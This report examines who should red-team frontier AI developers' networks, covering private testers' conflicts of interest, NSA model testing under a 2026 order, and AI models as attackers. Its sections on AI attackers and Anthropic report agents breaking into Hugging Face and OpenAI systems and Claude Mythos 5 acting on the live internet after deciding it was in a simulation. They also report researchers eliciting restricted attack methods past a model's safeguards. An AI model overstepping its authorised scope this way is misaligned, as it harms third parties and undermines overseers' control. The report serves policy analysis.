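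Export controls also apply to some testing tools and services. Since 2022, American rules have covered exports of software that builds, delivers or controls intrusion programs. They include a broad exception for legitimate security work and allow people to share details of a flaw to get it fixed. Most tests of an American developer should cause no problems, but a team that takes its tools to the developer's London office should check the rules first.

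The best-known prosecution concerned hacking services provided to the United Arab Emirates, not security testing. In September 2021 three former members of the American intelligence community and military agreed to pay more than $1.68 million to resolve the criminal charges. Prosecutors said the men had helped build systems that could break into a device without its owner clicking on anything. The men also worked without an export licence despite being told several times that they needed one. The agreement barred them from ever again holding an American security clearance.

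Unlike these men, a private red team works with its target's consent. Their case still shows that prosecutors may treat an operator's expertise as a controlled export even if he takes no classified files with him. In 2022 Congress separately barred people who leave certain intelligence posts from working for a foreign government, or for a company that one controls or largely finances, for 30 months after they leave. A testing firm with a foreign state among its main backers could find it harder to recruit them.

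### The client pays, sets the scope and owns the report

A private red team normally works for the company it attacks. The company decides which systems the team may enter, how long it has and who reads the results. It can exclude a poorly maintained research cluster from the test and still truthfully tell the public that elite testers examined its network.

Dependence on fees can lead a firm to understate or exaggerate what it finds. A firm that embarrasses its client may lose the contract, while one that finds nothing may seem not worth hiring again. There are very few frontier developers, so losing one as a client would hurt a specialist firm badly. The same firm may work for several competing developers, and a foreign intelligence service that broke into its files could then learn the weaknesses of all of them.

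A security firm can have several ties to the developer it tests, as SpecterOps does with OpenAI. SpecterOps tests OpenAI's network and helps produce training material that improves OpenAI's models. In April 2026 OpenAI named the firm among the first members of Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives approved defenders access to its advanced hacking models. SpecterOps now depends on OpenAI for fees and for some of its tools. This does not show that its tests are weak, and a tester who knows the company well may find more flaws.

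The 2026 paper on AI security priorities discloses the same kind of conflict. Three of its 12 authors work for Irregular, and two of them, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, founded the company and own shares in it. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations on red-teaming standards, company audits and public-private partnerships could expand the market for Irregular's services. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop that produced the rankings. The disclosure does not cover Palo Alto Networks, which employs another of the authors and also sells security testing.

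RAND tried to offset the conflict of interest through peer review. The reviewers had no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect, and they received the disclosure statement beforehand. RAND asked them whether the method could systematically favour the conflicted authors and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. Such a review could catch a slanted question or an exaggerated claim, but it could not undo earlier choices about whom to interview.

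The paper's support for government-led red teams is also some evidence against simple self-interest, since Irregular would hardly want that support if it cared only about sales. But Irregular also sells to governments. Its influence on the field also predates this paper. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* credits Lahav as a co-author of the RAND study that defined the five grades of attacker, so the head of a testing company helped write the scale developers may use to choose their tests.

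Gekker and colleagues suggest borrowing safeguards from financial auditing. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress restricted the consulting services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. AI developers could likewise separate testing from advice and change their testers periodically, and a government could reserve the right to make spot checks. Gekker and colleagues also call for research into whether different assessors reach the same result and whether companies that score well suffer fewer break-ins. Until someone has done that research, a pass from a famous firm is weaker evidence of good security than it sounds.

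A developer can do some of this without waiting for a law. Its board, rather than its security department, could hire the testers. The developer could also publish the scope of the test, including the systems left out, without revealing any weakness.

### Private teams with government help

The government could pay a private team, as the NSA already does for automated tests of defence contractors. This would weaken the developer's control over the scope and the report. It would also bring back some legal problems, because a private firm acting for the government can be subject to the Fourth Amendment.

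An agency could instead brief the team. Britain's financial regulators have run a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014. One private firm studies who is likely to attack a particular bank and how, and another uses those methods against the bank's live systems. A version for AI developers could begin with an agency's description of how a hostile intelligence service had approached similar companies. The best description might be classified, and the team's choice of attack could then reveal what it had read. Testers with clearances could receive such a briefing, but a former operator's clearance does not stay active automatically, so someone would have to sponsor him again.

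This seems the most practical hybrid, particularly if the agency can write the description without secrets.

An agency risks losing an exploit when it uses one in a test. Lending its exploits to a private team would be much riskier, because a contractor could keep a copy. In October 2025 a former general manager at an American defence contractor pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight components of hacking tools and selling them to a Russian broker. The company had made the tools for the American government and selected allies.

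### AI models as attackers

Of a state's advantages over private teams, AI is most likely to erode its lead in zero-days. A private team with a strong model can search the developer's software for unknown flaws, and no intelligence service is telling it to save them for later. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a congressional subcommittee that AI systems could act as "friendly attackers" and find weaknesses before an enemy does. He directs the Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers support, so he has some reason to stress the benefits.

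The UK AI Security Institute has measured how well models can carry out a whole attack. SpecterOps' *Introducing GhostWorks* (2026) describes the institute's test network, The Last Ones, as a simulated corporate network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in three of ten runs in April 2026, and a newer version did so in six of ten in May. Meserole reported that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also solved a complex network built by the institute.

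Ten runs are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If both versions of Mythos were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap this large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. Both versions were able to finish, which is more important than the gap between them.

The institute's network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalise models for setting off alarms, so it was far from a real operation. Suppose that defenders had a 5 per cent chance of noticing each of the 32 steps. They would miss all 32 about 19 per cent of the time (0.95³²), so a model that completes every step in 60 per cent of runs would finish unnoticed in about 12 per cent.

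A simulated network also has a route to the attacker's goal because its designers built one. The attacker does not have to recruit an employee, copy several terabytes of weights through a narrow connection, or stay hidden for a year. Meserole himself called for evaluations closer to real operations, including tests of the ability to remain in a network over time.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking evaluation accidentally broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's president, Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the agents had also penetrated OpenAI's own research infrastructure. He said they had combined previously unknown flaws with the use of account credentials. The agents started from inside OpenAI, so the incident resembles an assumed-breach test more than an external attack. Even so, it provides stronger evidence than any simulation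 does that AI can break through some of a frontier developer's defences. Dalton, an OpenAI employee, told a security conference that fully automated attacks "are real now", according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The accident also shows why a developer should be careful about letting AI agents test its network. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models reached real computer systems because an outside evaluator had misconfigured its test environment. In a separate test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, says the earliest of the three cases went undetected for about three months. It also quotes Anthropic's account that Mythos 5 correctly recognised that an action would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then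 "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

Human testers know they can be sued or prosecuted if they break the rules of engagement. An AI agent needs technical limits, such as a network filter that blocks every address the client has not approved. Those limits make the attack less realistic, since a hostile state's AI agents would have none.

AI therefore narrows the gap between private red teams and states mainly by helping small teams find flaws and do more work. States can use AI too, and they also have informants and stolen secrets. Even if a model did half the work of every attacker, a private team would still lack what only an intelligence service can collect.

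The strongest models also belong to the companies that most need testing. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, while the more widely available Fable 5 has the same weights but more filters on hacking requests, according to rud.is. A team testing Anthropic might need the company's permission to use the strongest model, and could lose access after an embarrassing report. The contract should guarantee access until the team has tested the repairs, whatever the team finds.

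## The NSA's testing of AI models in 2026

The American government, like a private red team, may need permission from AI developers to use their strongest models. During 2026, officials negotiated much more access, and President Trump put the NSA in the lead in judging which models are unusually good at hacking. Nothing published about this testing provides for an attack on a developer's own network, and the government's disputes with Anthropic gave developers new reasons to refuse such an attack.

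### From the Commerce Department to the NSA

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made the first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated their terms to suit the Trump administration. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026.

NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, because evaluators learn little about whether a model can write an attack if it refuses to try. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems and let evaluators from other agencies take part, so NSA staff may have tested models this way before the agency had a formal role.

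Anthropic's Mythos, which appeared in April, made this testing more urgent. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* linked the May agreements to officials' alarm at the model's hacking ability. CISA has the clearest authority to help private companies protect their networks, but according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), it did not have access to Mythos in late April, while the NSA and CAISI did.

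In the May announcement, CAISI was the AI industry's main point of contact for government testing. But Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models, and suggested that the White House preferred the spy agencies. In June, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) mentioned reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. CAISI did not stop entirely, since the joint assessment of China's Kimi K3 came out in July, but this doesn't show whether it could still publish findings on American models.

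### The order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after the White House shelved an earlier draft. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a much looser system.

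The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The Commerce Department only advises on the system's design.

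A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may help choose those partners. The partners may get the model before the public does, although news reports often describe the government's access as coming a month before public release. The review comes late for preventing theft, because a model's weights are worth stealing well before training ends.

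Critics have questioned whether the system is really voluntary. Christopher Koopman, who runs the policy group Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA can label a model using "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", Breaking Defense reported. He accepted that a developer could still refuse access. The NSA would presumably need the developer's help to test an unreleased model, so it could label a model against the developer's wishes mainly after release. The order attaches no penalty to the label, though the label could still influence a company's customers or investors.

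The order also rules out using its testing provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models. But Congress could still create one, and officials could still use other laws to restrict a model, as they did with Anthropic ten days later.

The order's security terms apply to the government's access to models. Developers may provide their models subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk" and other protections, so whoever handles a model for the government must keep it safe. The order does not require developers to secure the computers on which they trained their models, or to let anyone test those computers. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government. A developer could not sue under the order if its model leaked from an agency, so developers should put the protections in a signed contract.

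Trump's order makes it federal policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries and to strengthen private computer systems. But its specific instructions on network defence mostly cover the government's own systems and critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Treasury clearing house for software flaws comes closest to helping AI developers directly, since they use much of the software it would help repair. The Treasury must consult the NSA in setting up the clearing house, so a developer might reasonably ask whether the agency's hackers will see unfixed flaws.

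The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers without authorisation. Private red teams therefore have more reason than they did before June to worry about an AI agent straying outside the agreed targets.

### The August framework

On 4 August, White House staff showed companies the framework the order had called for. Axios reported that it defines a covered model as a closed one, whose weights the developer keeps private, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Many companies with weaker models will probably fall outside the framework. Officials from several agencies would join each review, and companies were encouraged to submit models close to their finished form.

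During the review, models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limits on which employees could do so. Axios does not specify whether these are government or company employees. The limits fit the order's terms on insider risk, and they are sensible if the government receives a copy of the weights, since each extra copy could be stolen. A developer could avoid that risk by keeping the model on its own machines and letting officials use it remotely, but the officials would then have to trust the company not to record their classified test questions.

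The framework excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download. This makes sense for preventing theft, because a thief gains little by stealing what the developer gives away, but less sense for a programme meant to find dangerous hacking skills. An intruder could also still tamper with an open model before its release. On the day the White House told developers about the exclusion, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* has since reported that officials might include open models.

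Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the framework's details, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed in September that the White House had not released it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders therefore cannot rule out a clause about developers' own security, but none of the published descriptions mentions one.

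### The NSA as tester and customer

On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told an audience in Maryland, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) explains that "access" could mean using a model through the company's service, running it on government computers or using it to test classified networks. Kosiba did not name the companies involved or say whether any had shared an unreleased model. He also did not make clear whether the early-access programme was fully working.

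The NSA wants to use these models as well as test them. A national security memorandum committed the government to giving national security staff the most capable models "without delay". It also directed intelligence and defence agencies to partner closely with the industry and avoid depending on a single supplier. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June.

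General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, has set up a joint task force to work out how to run commercial models safely on the most highly classified networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which cites Politico. A Cyber Command officer leads it, and the NSA's AI Security Center supplies most of the technical expertise. The task force has the hackers and AI specialists needed to test a developer's defenses against state-level attacks, but its reported job is to get commercial models onto government networks sooner, not to protect the models from foreign theft.

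As a customer, the NSA has reason to care whether a developer's models are safe from tampering, because a backdoor could end up on its own classified systems. This is a better motive for testing developers than its role under the June order. A developer would have trouble refusing a customer's request to check where a model came from and who could have altered it, although such a check would fall well short of an attack on its network.

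### Mythos on classified systems

In the most widely reported security test of 2026, a government tested its own networks with a developer's model. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said Rudd had told him this. Ten days later the quotation spread widely on social media, often as a claim that the model had hacked the NSA.

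Shashank Joshi, the Economist journalist who had quoted Warner, then explained that readers were missing the context. It was an authorised exercise, and Tom's Hardware reported that the testers had combined Mythos with other tools. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* adds that Warner was arguing for faster testing of models before release, not accusing Anthropic of anything.

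On 23 June an official gave a more modest account in the Associated Press's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run the tests together through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos with defenders. In the version NDTV carried, the official said the model had found certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

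The difference matters because a model might find a server with outdated software in minutes but then be blocked by another defence. Warner's account implies that Mythos got past such defences almost everywhere, whereas the official's account could be true even if Mythos found many weaknesses but broke in only a few times. Neither account is strong evidence, since Warner was repeating a private briefing and the official was anonymous and may have wanted to reassure the public. The official's account is more precise about what the model did and is probably safer to rely on, but it doesn't rule out that Mythos exploited some of the flaws later.

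Neither account specifies how many systems the testers chose, how much human help Mythos had or where it began its attack. Classified networks are normally separate from the internet, so the testers probably had to place the model inside them. If so, this was closer to an assumed-breach test than to an attack from abroad, and it shows little about how easily a foreign service could have reached those systems.

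The exercise was also much easier to arrange than a test of Anthropic would be, because the government could give consent itself. But the government and Anthropic did work together on a sensitive security test while the Pentagon was trying to stop buying from the company, so a political dispute evidently doesn't prevent technical cooperation, at least when the government owns the network.

### The government's disputes with Anthropic

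Anthropic and the Pentagon began to quarrel over Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude during contract negotiations in early 2026, when the Pentagon demanded the model for "all lawful purposes", Axios reported. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* says the Pentagon later argued in court filings that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. The Pentagon also left Anthropic out when it announced agreements with seven other AI companies to use their products on its classified networks.

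The NSA nevertheless carried on using Mythos, on an experimental basis according to a New York Times report that Defense One cited in August.

A second dispute began on 12 June, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more restricted version. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, presumably because it could not check everyone's nationality. IBTimes UK reports that some American partners kept their access to the earlier preview. More than 100 security experts and executives asked the government to withdraw the directive. They argued that Mythos was good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the restriction hurt defenders more than attackers.

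The directive also affected the government's own work. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 24 June, in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, that some NSA staff could no longer use the model. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

A weakness found by Amazon's researchers reportedly prompted the directive that led Anthropic to withdraw its best products. According to a Fortune report cited by IBTimes UK, the researchers had got a Mythos-class model to describe restricted methods of attack, and Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, took the problem to the Treasury secretary. The weakness was in the model's safeguards rather than Anthropic's network, and Anthropic thought it did not justify the government's response. A developer that invited the NSA to look for much more serious weaknesses would have to consider whether another department might react in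 the same way.

Politico reported on 18 June that Anthropic and the White House were drafting a scale for judging such problems. It would be based on how far someone had got past a model's safeguards, what they could then do and whether it had any real effect. A similar scale for network tests would be useful, particularly if the two sides agreed in advance which findings could lead to restrictions and how long the company would have to fix them first.

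### Who checks the NSA's judgement

Nobody outside the government can check a finding, which gives companies that worry about how officials will use it another reason for concern. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. She argues that the system will lack credibility without qualified outsiders to catch errors.

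The Treasury and CISA share responsibility for the benchmark, so the order divides the work slightly more than this suggests. But the NSA's view will probably prevail, because it knows far more about hacking than the Treasury does and had Mythos before CISA did. The director must also consult several other officials, though they all work for the same president.

Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and one run by MITRE, assess the testing standards. These private or university organisations work mainly for the government, already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and do not depend on AI developers for money. But the centres she names have contracts with the Pentagon, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the NSA. Government agencies would still make the final decision, so the proposal would do more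 to reduce technical mistakes than to stop an agency from reaching the answer it wanted.

The NSA does not appear to have publicly answered her criticism, though others had already defended the secrecy. According to the Daily Signal, supporters of the framework cited national security and said the framework was still changing. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works. A Semafor columnist thought critics were wrong to suspect a cover-up, because there was not yet much of a system to hide. That may explain why the framework was unpublished in August, but that explanation becomes less convincing the longer officials use the framework.

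Chilson's distinction would also suit a test of a developer's defences. The NSA could keep its methods secret and still publish who may order a test, who receives the results and how a company can dispute them.

### Tests of the developers' own networks

No government team is publicly known to have attacked a frontier AI developer's network with the developer's consent. The Commerce Department's announcement, the June order and Kosiba's remarks all concern access to models. A secret test is possible, since neither CISA nor the NSA routinely names its clients. But the developers have publicised their other work with the government, and one that had withstood such a test by the NSA would have an obvious reason to publicise that too.

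In September 2026 the companies made two further commitments, neither of which clearly fills this gap. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same (ANI, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion*). Amodei's promise was part of a plan to control the pace of AI development. Evaluators who work at a company every day might notice lax security, but noticing it is different from trying to steal the weights.

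On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord. *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (Forbes, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The controls could include security, and an auditor could confirm, for example, that two employees must approve any access to the model weights, but only an attack would show whether an intruder could impersonate both employees. The reported terms leave unclear whether the auditors must examine security, and the accord is not legally enforceable.
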